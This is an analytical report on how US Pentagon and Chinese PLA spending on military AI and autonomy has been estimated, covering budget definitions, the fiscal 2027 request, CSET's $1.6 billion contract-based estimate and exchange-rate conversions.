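# US and Chinese military spending on AI: what the comparisons show

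## How much does the Pentagon spend on AI?

The Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon), which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, publishes its budget in thousands of pages, but there is no single figure for its spending on artificial intelligence (AI). For fiscal 2020, counts run from $0.8 billion to about $4 billion. For fiscal 2027, one set of budget documents can yield totals from about $2 billion to more than $100 billion, depending on which items a reader counts as AI and whether they include money that Congress has not granted. Officials, analysts and journalists have tried since about 2018 to compare US military spending on AI with China's, but outsiders can only estimate what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) spends. The figure they quote most often is "more than $1.6 billion" a year.

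### Requests, accounts and definitions

Each year the administration sends Congress a budget request. Congress authorizes programs in one law and provides the money in another, the appropriation. The cash leaves the Treasury later, as outlays, sometimes years later. These amounts can differ a good deal. For fiscal 2025 the administration asked for $310.7 billion to develop and buy weapons and Congress appropriated $315.8 billion, while the funding finally available came to $329.9 billion, according to the Department of Defense (2026) in its yearly book of weapon costs. Most of the AI totals in the press are requests. (A fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and takes its name from the year in which it ends.)

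The money also sits in separate accounts. Procurement pays for finished items that go into use or into stock. Research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) has eight numbered "budget activities", which run from basic research through prototypes to software pilot programs. The first three make up the Pentagon's science and technology program, which accounts for $25.7 billion of the $343.7 billion RDT&E request for 2027. A third account, operation and maintenance, covers running costs, including some AI computing. None of these accounts is specifically for AI. AI is mostly software inside something else, such as an aircraft or a maintenance system, and the budget lists that larger item rather than the AI within it.

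Estimates also depend on what counts as AI. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy defines it as machines doing work that usually takes a human mind, such as spotting patterns or making predictions. Autonomy, which overlaps with AI, is a system's ability to act without continuous human control. The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, uses "autonomy" only for systems that choose among courses of action by themselves, not for automated ones that follow fixed rules. A program that sorts intelligence reports uses AI but doesn't steer a vehicle. A drone piloted from the ground may have very little AI or autonomy, but the Pentagon often budgets "autonomous and remotely operated systems" as one category.

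### Counting by keyword

The most careful public attempt to identify AI spending in the Pentagon's budget is *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It covers the science and technology part of the fiscal 2020 research budget books of the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. The books are divided into program elements, which contain projects, which in turn contain smaller pieces of work that the paper calls components. The study covered 143 program elements, 674 projects and 2,312 components.

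The team searched the descriptions at every tier for two lists of keywords. The AI list included "machine learning", "computer vision" and "neural network". The autonomy list included "unmanned", "robot" and "swarm", as well as broad words such as "algorithm" and "predictive". The AI keywords matched 13 program elements, 62 projects and 287 components. The team then calculated three totals from the matches. The first is the cost of every matching component, and the second is the full cost of every matching program element. The third, a maximum, is the full cost of the matching elements, plus matching projects from the other elements and matching components from the other projects.

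AI-related science and technology funding, fiscal 2018 to 2020, in millions of dollars:

| Way of counting | Basic research | Applied research | Advanced research | Three-year total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By component | 1,727 | 2,878 | 1,281 | 5,886 | 1,962 |
| By program element | 3,157 | 2,547 | 201 | 5,905 | 1,968 |
| Maximum | 3,880 | 5,587 | 2,098 | 11,565 | 3,855 |

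Searching the same budget books for the same words gives either roughly $2 billion a year or nearly twice that. The element sum is too high in some places because one mention of AI causes everything under a heading to be counted. The Air Force's University Research Initiatives, worth $1.15 billion over fiscal 2018 to 2024, matched because its description lists AI as a topic alongside nanotechnology and sensor networks, but none of its six components mentions AI. The element sum is too low in other places because it misses AI work under headings that do not mention AI. This is why advanced research comes to $201 million by element and $1,281 million by component. The two three-year totals nearly agree only because the errors in basic and advanced research happen to cancel.

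Konaev and colleagues thought the component sum was the closest to actual AI research spending, though probably an undercount, because some projects do not break down their costs in that much detail. The maximum misses less AI research but includes all the non-AI spending. All the estimates may be inflated, since program managers had reason to put "AI" into descriptions of work that contained little of it. The team was "moderately confident" in its figures and advised readers to treat them more as a sign of priorities than as an accounting of spending.

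The yearly figures need the same caution. The maximum rises from about $3.6 billion in 2018 to $4.1 billion in 2020, then falls to $3.2 billion in 2021, while the element sum keeps rising slightly. The maximum most likely falls because the books gave component costs only up to 2020, so the 2021 figure leaves them out.

The three-year totals for autonomy were much larger, ranging from $14.3 billion to $23.4 billion. More than two-thirds of the AI money was also counted as autonomy money, so adding the two totals would count that share twice. Less than a third of the autonomy money was also counted as AI. Some of the overlap comes from the keywords, because the AI list includes "autonomous system" and "autonomous vehicle," and anything that matches those terms also matches "autonomous" on the autonomy list. The finding that Pentagon AI research leans heavily toward unmanned systems is probably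 right, but the method is biased toward it.

Two other counts for fiscal 2020 show how much the counting rule matters. Bloomberg Government, a research service, arrived at about $4 billion, which is close to CSET's maximum for the year but covers different things. Bloomberg's analysts added up 222 individual activities, much as in the component method, but used fewer keywords. They also went beyond science and technology to include budget activities 4 to 7, which cover prototypes and working systems. CSET's 2021 report on the PLA used a far lower American figure, $0.8 to $1.3 billion, when it found that the two militaries spent roughly the same on AI. The Pentagon's official AI figure for that year, $927 million, falls inside that range. It covered the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's main AI office, and Project Maven, an image-recognition program. American totals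 for 2020 from reputable sources can therefore differ by a factor of four or five.

### The official totals up to 2026

The Pentagon's headline figures have changed scope over time. The 2020 figures were $927 million for AI and $3.7 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. The 2021 request had $800 million for AI and $1.7 billion for autonomy. The AI figure had reached $1.8 billion by fiscal 2024, and the figure cited for 2026 was $13.4 billion.

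Most of that jump comes from a change in what is counted. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) breaks down the $13.4 billion: $9.4 billion for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for maritime craft, $734 million for underwater systems, $210 million for ground vehicles, $1.2 billion for software and integration across all of these, and $200 million for AI and automation technologies. The fair comparison, though still a loose one, is with the 2020 total for AI and unmanned systems together, about $4.6 billion, which means the request roughly tripled in six years. Comparing the 2026 request with the $1.8 billion for 2024 would overstate the growth, suggesting a sevenfold rise in two years.

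The $200 million figure is no better as a measure of spending on AI alone. Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* found $582 million in the same request for Alpha-1, a shared effort that covers data labelling and tools for deploying AI models, and $486 million for basic AI research and development in the Army. Each item is more than twice the $200 million presented as the AI total.

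The $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy had no budget line of its own, although CDO Magazine described it as the first dedicated one. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, searched the budget documents for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated" and found the money in 348 budget lines, 62 of them in procurement. Much like CSET's total, the $13.4 billion comes from searching the budget and deciding what to count.

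It is also unclear whether the department has a better count for its own use. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told DoD to improve how it inventories its AI activities. Without a complete list of projects, DoD cannot fully total their cost. Two years earlier, Konaev and colleagues had asked DoD to state clearly its overall funding for AI and for autonomy, and how much of the money falls under both.

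### The 2027 request

The fiscal 2027 request, which went to Congress in April 2026, is much larger. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and "Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control", the effort to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services in one network. That includes $46 billion for computing infrastructure, $6.8 billion for putting AI into existing platforms, systems and office work, $2.3 billion for two command systems (Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network), and $2.2 billion for research on AI itself.

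That last item is the closest match to what CSET counted, and it is barely above the component method's estimate of about $2 billion a year for 2018 to 2020. The categories do not match exactly, and the $6.8 billion surely includes some development work, so this is weak evidence about research. But it suggests that the growth is mainly in buying computers and applying AI, and much less in inventing new methods.

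A second huge sum belongs to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that the Pentagon set up in 2025 to take over from Replicator, the Biden administration's program for fielding thousands of cheap drones. It received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026; the 2027 request has up to $54.6 billion for it, as DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reported. Calling all of this AI spending would be a stretch. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides $53.6 billion of it as follows:

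| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defense against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Logistics sites, containers and transport | 13.5 |
| Software and interfaces that let systems work together | 4.5 |
| Operators, exercises and upkeep | 4.3 |

The software line, less than a tenth of the total, is the only one that is plainly about autonomy as engineers use the word.

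Nearly all of this money, including the money for purchases, is in the research account (RDT&E). Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, told DefenseScoop that research money suits an office whose designs change within weeks, and that the rules let the office buy items with it as long as it does not order large lots of one thing. Anyone who uses the RDT&E account to measure American military research will therefore also count billions of dollars' worth of drones.

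The Overview also gives a total of $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, which is different from the Autonomous Warfare Group's $54.6 billion. It includes $39.2 billion of the group's money and $14.8 billion from elsewhere in the budget, but excludes the $14.4 billion for stopping enemy drones. Adding the two totals would count the $39.2 billion twice.

Applied to the 2027 budget documents, CSET's 2020 method would miss almost all of this spending, about $100 billion. The Autonomous Warfare Group's funding is in budget activity 4, just outside science and technology, and the computing money is not in the research account at all.

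### Three figures for the computing money

Press reports have given the Pentagon's planned spending on AI computing as $4.2 billion, as $29.5 billion and as $46 billion. All three figures are correct, and the two smaller ones are parts of the largest. The Department of War's line-by-line table of the request shows how:

- $29.5 billion in procurement for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, under the bland label "Major Equipment, OSD"
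- $4.2 billion in procurement for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's shared networks, under the label "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure"
- $12.3 billion in operation and maintenance for the same agency

Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* relied on the procurement list, where only the second item has AI in its name, and treated that item as the whole program. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* covers the first item, the "AI Arsenal", which consists of secure data centers at several sites and the graphics processors and supercomputers to fill them. The Overview confusingly uses the name "AI Arsenal" for all $46 billion. It also describes the sum as a multi-year investment, so the Pentagon does not expect to spend $46 billion on computing in a single year, even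 if Congress approves the full amount.

### What Congress has granted

Congress has not yet approved the request, which combines $1.1 trillion in ordinary yearly funding with $350 billion in "mandatory" funding. Congress would have to pass the mandatory part in a separate bill through reconciliation, a special budget procedure outside the yearly appropriations. The Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, described this part as a one-time increase. AI and drones depend on it more than almost anything else in the budget. All $46 billion for computing would come from reconciliation, which is at least 79 percent of the $58.5 billion for AI and command networks. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists $53.6 billion in mandatory funding and $1 billion in ordinary funding for the Autonomous Warfare Group, so the mandatory share there is 98 percent.

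The House, the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee have all backed the full $1 billion, the first two in their authorization bills. The Senate committee, however, wants to withhold part of the group's funds until DoD delivers some overdue reports. The reconciliation money has met more resistance. Senate appropriators were already doubtful about another defense reconciliation bill in June 2026, Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* for Defense One.

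As a partial solution, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed in November to move nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into ordinary funding, according to *Defense, 2027*, its summary of the bill. Drones are among the bill's priorities, but even the full $69 billion would not cover the drone and computing requests, and large parts of it are also sought for munitions and the Golden Dome missile shield, which alone takes $9.4 billion. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress needs steady yearly increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve it.

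None of these bills was law by mid-November 2026. Daniels (2026) wrote in *FY 2027 Defense Funding*, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that at the end of October both the defense appropriation and the reconciliation bill were still waiting for Congress to act after the midterm elections. The Pentagon is running on a stopgap law that freezes its spending levels through 11 December, Hadley (2026) reported in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*, for Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Autonomous Warfare Group's last full-year sum on record is still the $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, less than half a percent of the headline figure.

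## How was the estimate of Chinese military AI spending made?

The estimate that the PLA spends "more than $1.6 billion" a year on AI comes from a single multiplication. Researchers at CSET found that 1.9 percent of the public equipment contracts in a sample of Chinese military purchases from 2020 involved AI or autonomy, and they applied that percentage to an equipment budget of about $86 billion. They had little other data to use, because China announces its total defense budget but doesn't break down the equipment money. Outsiders therefore cannot search its budget for AI spending as CSET did with the Pentagon's.

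CSET had made an earlier estimate from entirely different data, with an upper limit of $2.7 billion. It later conflated the two estimates.

### Unexplained money in the science budget

Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, focused mainly on civilian research. They wanted to test claims that the Chinese government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, and concluded that a few billion was more likely. Their estimate of military spending was secondary, and they held it with "very low certainty".

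They began with the Ministry of Finance's accounts for 2018. These put science and technology spending by central and local governments at 832.7 billion yuan, but the individual items add up to only 523.9 billion. From there they took three steps:

1. They treated the missing 308.8 billion yuan ($44.8 billion) as military spending, although they thought it "highly unlikely" that all of it was.
2. They assumed that 60 percent of this money went to R&D, which gives about 185 billion yuan ($27 billion). The percentage comes from a 2014 study by Yutao Sun and Cong Cao, who had estimated 57.5 percent for China's defense agencies in 2011.
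3. They assumed that AI took between 1 and 10 percent of the R&D money, as it seemed to in civilian programs. The result is 1.8 to 19 billion yuan, or $0.3 to $2.7 billion.

The first step counts all 308.8 billion yuan as military, which probably makes the result too high. Sun and Cao had linked only the central government's unexplained spending to the military, and about 88 billion yuan of the total was central. The rest was local. (An endnote puts the local part at 300 billion, which cannot be right because the two parts would then exceed the total. About 221 billion would fit.) Acharya and Arnold included the local money because the central sum had fallen from about 105 billion yuan in 2011, and they doubted that military science spending had shrunk. That justifies counting some of the local money, but hardly all of it. With the central money alone, the same steps give roughly $80 million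 to $770 million. The low end of the published range is not a true minimum, since it also includes all the local money.

The AI share matters more because it accounts for the whole range from $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion. Acharya and Arnold had no data on how the PLA divides its research money among technologies, so they based the share on two civilian programs. AI made up 1 to 3 percent of grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder of basic research. For applied research, they searched project descriptions in the National Key R&D Programs. Projects matching a strict set of keywords received 3 percent of the money, and projects matching a broader set received 13 percent. They lowered the second figure to 10 percent, partly because much of that money went to robots and "smart" infrastructure that might involve little AI research.

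### A second look at the AI share

Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, examined the same civilian programs in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*. They began with the hypothesis that Chinese figures are too vague about timing, sources and purpose to support a credible comparison. They proposed to count a sum only if it came from the central government, went to AI, funded R&D and had actually been paid out. One of their examples was a $15 billion AI fund announced by the city of Tianjin. Observers had compared it with US federal research spending, although the fund was local, would probably not go only to research, and was a plan covering an unstated number of years.

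In the follow-up, *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (2020), Colvin, Liu and colleagues left out military spending. They found an AI share of about 1 percent for the science foundation, close to CSET's low end, but only 0.7 percent for the Key R&D Programs, compared with CSET's 3 to 13 percent. Their keyword search turned up 61 projects, but after reading the descriptions they classed only 11 as mainly about AI.

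Much of the gap comes from how AI is defined. Colvin and colleagues used a US government scheme that puts robotics, networks and several other fields in separate categories, so a robotics project that relies heavily on AI isn't counted as AI. Under the same scheme, about a third of American civilian spending on AI research falls outside the AI category. The 0.7 percent figure is therefore somewhat low. Still, if AI's share of Chinese military R&D were 0.7 to 1 percent, Acharya and Arnold's method would give only $0.2 to $0.3 billion. The $2.7 billion ceiling assumes both a broad definition of AI and that the military received all of the unexplained money.

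Colvin and colleagues also doubted that anyone could extend such shares to the rest of the budget. The two programs accounted for only about 10 percent of the roughly $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on civilian R&D in 2018, and both teams had picked programs already known to fund AI. Colvin and colleagues concluded that it was "not possible to credibly estimate" the wider civilian total. The military total is unlikely to be easier to estimate, since far less of the data is public.

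### From 66,207 notices to 343 contracts

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) looked at purchases instead, using 66,207 procurement notices that PLA units and state-owned defense companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Some were inquiries or calls for bids, while 21,086 announced that a company had won an equipment contract. Of those, 18,354 were public and gave details such as the buyer and the winner.

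The team searched the names of the public contracts for 14 keywords, including "intelligent", "unmanned", "algorithm" and "learning", and found 523 matches. They read the matches and removed 180 that were not clearly related to AI, such as contracts for military education, which matched "learning", and one for an "intelligent welding system". That left 343, or 1.9 percent of the public contracts.

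About a quarter of the 66,207 notices were confidential or secret. The proportion was 12 percent among contract awards but just over half among notices of requirements, in which units set out what they need. This may be because the PLA never announces the award of many sensitive contracts, though these counts alone cannot prove it.

Just over a third of the AI contracts (121) were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, such as software to analyze satellite images, and 38 were for maintenance and logistics. Fewer were for electronic and information warfare (29), simulation and training (22), command and control (15) and target recognition (14). Private companies were the most common suppliers, and most of them had fewer than 50 employees.

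Fedasiuk and colleagues defined AI broadly, including off-the-shelf drones and automatic weather monitoring. They said it was hard to tell from a notice whether an aircraft was autonomous or remotely piloted. Sorting the contracts by use was also uncertain. When they checked their labels with Elicit, an AI research assistant, its labels matched theirs half the time at first and 62 percent of the time after they revised some of their own.

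Equipment took about 41 percent of the PLA's official budget in 2017, the last year with a published breakdown. The team assumed it took the same share of the $209 billion budget for 2021, or $86 billion, and estimated AI spending in 2020 as 1.9 percent of that, or about $1.6 billion. Using the 2021 budget for a 2020 estimate makes little difference. The budget had been growing by a little over 6 percent a year, so the 2020 budget would lower the result to about $1.5 billion.

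### Counting contracts instead of money

A much bigger problem is that the estimate multiplies $86 billion by AI's share of the number of contracts, 1.9 percent, rather than its share of their value. The contracts ranged from toilet seats and ball bearings to finished combat drones, and each counted once. The method works only if AI's share of the money is the same as its share of the contracts. *Harnessed Lightning* does not give a total value for the 18,354 contracts, so readers cannot check this.

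The 205 AI contracts that listed a price were small, averaging about $240,000 and totaling about $49 million. They ranged from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform to manage drone data. An endnote gives the total as "3.5 billion RMB", or around $500 million, but that must be a mistake. The average price in the same endnote, 1.6 million yuan, implies a total of roughly 330 million yuan, and the slightly higher average in the main text implies about 350 million.

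If the 138 contracts without a price cost as much on average as the others, and the PLA kept buying at the same rate all year, its public AI contracts would be worth about $120 million a year. The $1.6 billion estimate is 13 times that. Divided among a full year's AI contracts, it comes to about $3 million each, as much as the most expensive one the team found.

This doesn't prove that $1.6 billion is too high. Much of the equipment budget presumably goes to ships, aircraft and missiles, and Fedasiuk and colleagues thought that major programs were probably classified or otherwise missing from their data. Those weapons may contain a lot of AI or very little, and a sample of small public contracts is poor evidence either way.

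The result also depends on whose contracts are counted. In the table below, only the first row is CSET's estimate. The other rows show the results of applying the same method to other counts in *Harnessed Lightning*.

| Public contracts counted | AI-related | Share | Share of $86 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers (18,354) | 343 | 1.9% | $1.6 billion |
| All buyers, before manual review | 523 | 2.8% | $2.5 billion |
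| Five service branches only (3,726) | 188 | 5.0% | $4.3 billion |
| All other buyers (14,628) | 155 | 1.1% | $0.9 billion |

The service branches, such as the Navy and the Ground Force, awarded only a fifth of the public contracts. Most of the others came from state-owned arms companies, research institutes and military academies. The biggest buyer of AI was the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned maker of missiles and satellites, with 82 contracts. A sensor it buys may be a part for something that the PLA will pay for later.

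CSET used the overall share, which was more cautious than using the service branches' share. The branches' share would raise the estimate to $4.3 billion, and using it could be justified because the branches buy the equipment that the forces use. But their public contracts are no more likely to include the largest weapons programs, so the higher figure has the same weakness.

### Is $1.6 billion a floor?

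Fedasiuk and colleagues described their estimate as a floor, meaning the PLA probably spends at least this much. They thought the most expensive AI projects were likely to be classified. They also noted that AI was still an emerging technology, so more of the money would go to R&D than to buying finished products.

Both points are plausible, and they are good reasons to think that the PLA spends more on AI than its public contracts show. But the public contracts show about $120 million a year, and the $1.6 billion figure depends on the assumption about money and contracts. If AI contracts are smaller than average, the multiplication may have overstated spending. The strict minimum in the data is the $49 million in listed prices. The $1.6 billion is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

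According to the chapter on method, the estimate holds only if public contracts reflect how the PLA ranks emerging technologies. In its online summary, CSET leaves out this condition and calls it "likely" that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion.

Fedasiuk and colleagues then combined this result with the earlier one and put PLA spending on AI at "between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion". The lower number is an estimate of purchases in 2020 and the upper number is a maximum for research in 2018, so they are not two ends of one range. If the PLA bought $1.6 billion of AI equipment and spent another $2.7 billion on AI research, it spent over $4 billion in total. Their looser conclusion, that annual spending was "in the low billions of U.S. dollars", is easier to defend, though the same data could also support a figure below $1 billion.

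### Newer contract data

In a later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used a larger collection of procurement notices to study who supplies the PLA with AI. (Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology, companies and research available to its military.) They used keywords and large language models to find 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 awards that listed a price were worth $535.5 million in total, an average of about $256,000 each, which is close to the 2020 average.

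The $535.5 million is a sum of published prices over two years, so it is not an update of the $1.6 billion. It excludes classified contracts and those without a price, and some notices from early 2023 are missing. McFaul and colleagues said their data almost certainly understate what the PLA buys, and did not claim that the public contracts are representative.

The priced AI contracts came to $49 million over eight months of 2020 and $183.2 million over the last eight months of 2024. The difference may not reflect rapid growth, because the newer study used a different search method and included smart manufacturing, whereas the older one had removed automated manufacturing equipment. A comparison within the newer data is safer. Between May–December 2023 and the same months of 2024, the value of AI awards rose by 12.5 percent. Their number rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 percent,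 although the study gives it as 16 percent.

The newer contracts also show that counting contracts can be misleading. Among suppliers with at least two awards, companies that did not report state ownership won the most contracts, 764, worth a total of $100.8 million. State-owned companies won fewer contracts, but theirs were worth $242.9 million.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied the PLA's requests for bids, which come before contracts. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and examined those for command, intelligence, communications and targeting. The PLA wanted software to help commanders make decisions, tools to detect ships and submarines, and systems for making and spotting deepfakes. Some requests involved large language models, which were not yet widely used at the time of the 2020 contracts.

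These documents are requests, so they are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it spends. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues took as a sign of experiments and prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons systems. As with the contracts, the public part of the procurement system mostly shows small projects, and any large AI programs are outside it.

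People were still quoting the 2021 estimate in December 2026, six years after the contracts it was based on, and neither study's figures can replace it. CSET put the raw award data for 2020 on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and data, where others can recount the awards. The requests from 2023 and 2024 are no longer accessible online.

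## Can the American and Chinese figures be compared?

The American and Chinese figures can be compared only loosely. In 2021 Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that the PLA's spending on AI was probably "on par" with the US military's. They warned that the two countries define AI differently, count spending differently and use currencies with different purchasing power, but they did not adjust the totals for these differences. Depending on the adjustments, the same data can show a large American lead, rough parity or a modest Chinese lead.

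### Counting autonomy on both sides

The parity finding compares a Chinese range of $1.6 to $2.7 billion a year with an American range of $0.8 to $1.3 billion for AI in 2020. The Chinese range is higher, but it also covers more. Thirty-five percent of the Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, which most analyses of the Pentagon's budget count under autonomy, separately from AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues acknowledged the difference in an endnote, and in the main text they gave a separate American figure of $1.7 to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems.

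The American figure comparable to the Chinese count is therefore the sum of the two, $2.5 to $4.8 billion. The $1.6 billion estimate is between one-third and two-thirds of that. The two countries' ranges still overlap slightly, because China's highest figure is just above the lowest American one.

Even the American sum is uncertain. Its low end may be too low for 2020, since the Pentagon requested the $0.8 billion and $1.7 billion for fiscal 2021, and the Pentagon's official totals for 2020 add up to $4.6 billion. The sum could also be too high if some programs are counted twice, under both headings, as many were in CSET's keyword search of the research budget.

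The alternative is to exclude vehicles from the Chinese count. That leaves 222 contracts, or 1.2 percent of the public total, and the same multiplication gives about $1.0 billion, which is within the American range for AI alone. So "on par" is a fair description if vehicles are excluded, but the US has a clear lead if they are included. Excluding whole contracts is crude, because a drone contract may pay for a lot of AI or for none.

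The American figures cover both research and purchases, whereas the $1.6 billion covers only purchases. Adding CSET's separate and very uncertain range for research, $0.3 to $2.7 billion, gives $1.9 to $4.3 billion, not far below the American sum. But this probably counts some research twice. The $1.6 billion comes from China's equipment budget, which pays for R&D as well as purchases, according to *Estimating Foreign Military Investment* (Yerger, Hodgins and Ma, 2024), a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

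### What a yuan buys

A dollar figure for Chinese spending depends on the conversion rate. The market exchange rate is what banks and traders pay for a currency. The purchasing power parity (PPP) rate is the number of yuan needed in China to buy what one dollar buys in the United States. In 2020 the market rate was about 6.9 yuan to the dollar, and the World Bank's PPP rate for the whole economy was about 4.18.

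At the market exchange rate, $1.6 billion is about 11 billion yuan. Converted back at the purchasing-power rate of 4.18 yuan to the dollar, that is $2.6 billion, or about 1.65 times as much. This is what the same goods would cost in the United States if the PLA bought the same mix of things as the whole Chinese economy.

Fedasiuk and colleagues seem to have misread this rate. An endnote puts the yuan's purchasing power at "more than four times that of the U.S. dollar", but a PPP rate of about four means that about four yuan buy in China what one dollar buys in the United States. The slip affects their remark that the AI contracts were small even after adjusting for purchasing power. The average contract of $240,000 becomes about $400,000 at PPP, whereas multiplying by four would give nearly $1 million. The $1.6 billion is unaffected because they left it at market rates.

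The economy-wide PPP rate is a poor fit for weapons. It averages the prices of everything from haircuts to housing, and much of the price gap between China and the US comes from low Chinese wages. The World Bank also publishes a separate PPP rate for machinery and equipment, as Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) noted in *Estimating China's Defense Spending*. In 2017 that rate was 9.3 yuan to the dollar, while the market rate was 6.8. The same kind of equipment therefore cost more in China than in the US, and converting at the machinery rate makes Chinese spending look smaller than converting at the market rate does. The World Bank's surveys for 2005 and 2011 had shown the same pattern. Fravel and colleagues attribute it partly to tariffs, sanctions, small markets and the cost of learning to use or copy foreign technology.

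A rate for machinery may not suit missiles and drones, since China makes most of its weapons itself. Yerger and colleagues assumed that most military research and about two-thirds of procurement involve goods that are not traded internationally. They applied the economy-wide PPP rate to that share of spending and the market rate to the rest, and got a blended rate of 4.78 for equipment. They took the proportions from the US defense budget because China does not publish its own. The table applies each rate to the same 11 billion yuan.

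| Conversion rate | Yuan per dollar | PLA spending on AI |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank PPP, machinery and equipment (2017) | 9.3 | $1.2 billion |
| Market rate (2020) | 6.9 | $1.6 billion |
| Yerger and colleagues' rate for military equipment (2020) | 4.78 | $2.3 billion |
| World Bank PPP, whole economy (2020) | 4.18 | $2.6 billion |

The American figure for AI and autonomy is $2.5 to $4.8 billion, and the Chinese figure could be anything from a quarter of that to slightly above it. The choice of exchange rate affects the comparison about as much as the choice of definition.

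Peter Robertson, an economist at the University of Western Australia, has tried to build a purchasing power parity (PPP) rate specifically for armed forces. His rate, described in *Debating defence budgets* (Robertson 2021), combines skill-adjusted relative wages for personnel, the economy-wide PPP rate for operations, and relative equipment prices, each weighted by its share of the military budget. By this measure, China's 2019 budget was 1.62 times its value at market exchange rates. The economy-wide rate gives a similar figure, but *The Military Rise of China* (Robertson 2024) found that the extra purchasing power mostly reflects China's much larger number of active personnel.

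Fravel and colleagues think Robertson also overstates how cheap those personnel are. His 2019 study used a rate of 1.2 yuan to the dollar for military labor. They compared sergeants' actual pay, about $2,730 a month in the US Army and 7,300 yuan in the PLA, and got a rate of 2.7. Whichever rate is right, it depends so heavily on soldiers' pay that it is a poor guide to the price of software or image-recognition systems.

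A conversion rate for AI spending would need its own mix of PPP and market exchange rates. PPP is a reasonable guide for programmers' salaries and small drones, which are cheap in China. But advanced chips trade at world prices, and US export controls can push the price in China higher. FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, notes that the Pentagon's latest report on the PLA describes it as still reliant on American AI chips. Fedasiuk and colleagues found Chinese suppliers that made a business of reselling foreign components to sanctioned military buyers, and they presumably charge for the risk.

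The contract notices give too little technical detail to work out how the $1.6 billion was divided. If half went to local labor and drones and half to chips at world prices, the labor and drones would be worth $1.3 billion at PPP and the chips $0.8 billion, or $2.1 billion in total. If the PLA had to pay 50 percent above the world price for its chips, the total would fall to about $1.9 billion.

### What China's budget leaves out

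All these conversions start from China's official defense budget, which is incomplete. It leaves out some military R&D, parts of the space program, mobilization funds and some running costs of provincial bases, according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It also excludes the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. The Pentagon estimated in 2025 that real spending was 32 to 63 percent higher than the official budget. In 2002 it had thought spending might be at least four times the official figure.

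Of the spending missing from China's official military budget, research money matters most for AI. National Review's *China's Hidden Military Spending* states that the budget contains no military R&D. Yerger and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say it covers R&D at the PLA's own institutes but not at other agencies, universities or arms companies. They estimate the missing part at about 262 billion yuan ($38 billion at market exchange rates), including 118 billion yuan from central agencies that publish no accounts and 105 billion yuan from universities.

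The university figure is uncertain. Yerger and colleagues used an Australian database that rates Chinese universities by how risky their military ties are. From those ratings, they estimated the share of each university's research money that went to defense, from 10 percent for low-risk universities to 50 percent for the riskiest. They supported the top share with anecdotal evidence, such as one institute that spent 52 percent of its research budget on defense. Fravel and colleagues have a similar total for 2024, about 250 billion yuan. If 1.9 percent of 262 billion yuan went to AI, it would add $0.7 billion to PLA spending. At 10 percent, the top share in CSET's older estimate, it would add $3.8 billion.

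Data on equipment spending is also scarce. Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET relied on the 2017 breakdown, the last in China's defense white papers, but China has also reported breakdowns to the United Nations for 2020, 2021 and 2022. Equipment made up 37 percent of reported spending in 2020, or 480 billion yuan. Applying the 1.9 percent share to that sum gives $1.3 billion instead of $1.6 billion. However, NDU Press (2022), the publisher of the US National Defense University, cautions that such self-reported data are only as reliable as the reporting government wants them to be.

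Military-civil fusion creates a different kind of gap in the figures. When the PLA buys software from a private company, its budget shows the price but not what investors, local governments or other customers paid to develop the software. Many of the private suppliers in the 2020 contracts had received equipment, staff or capital directly or indirectly from the state.

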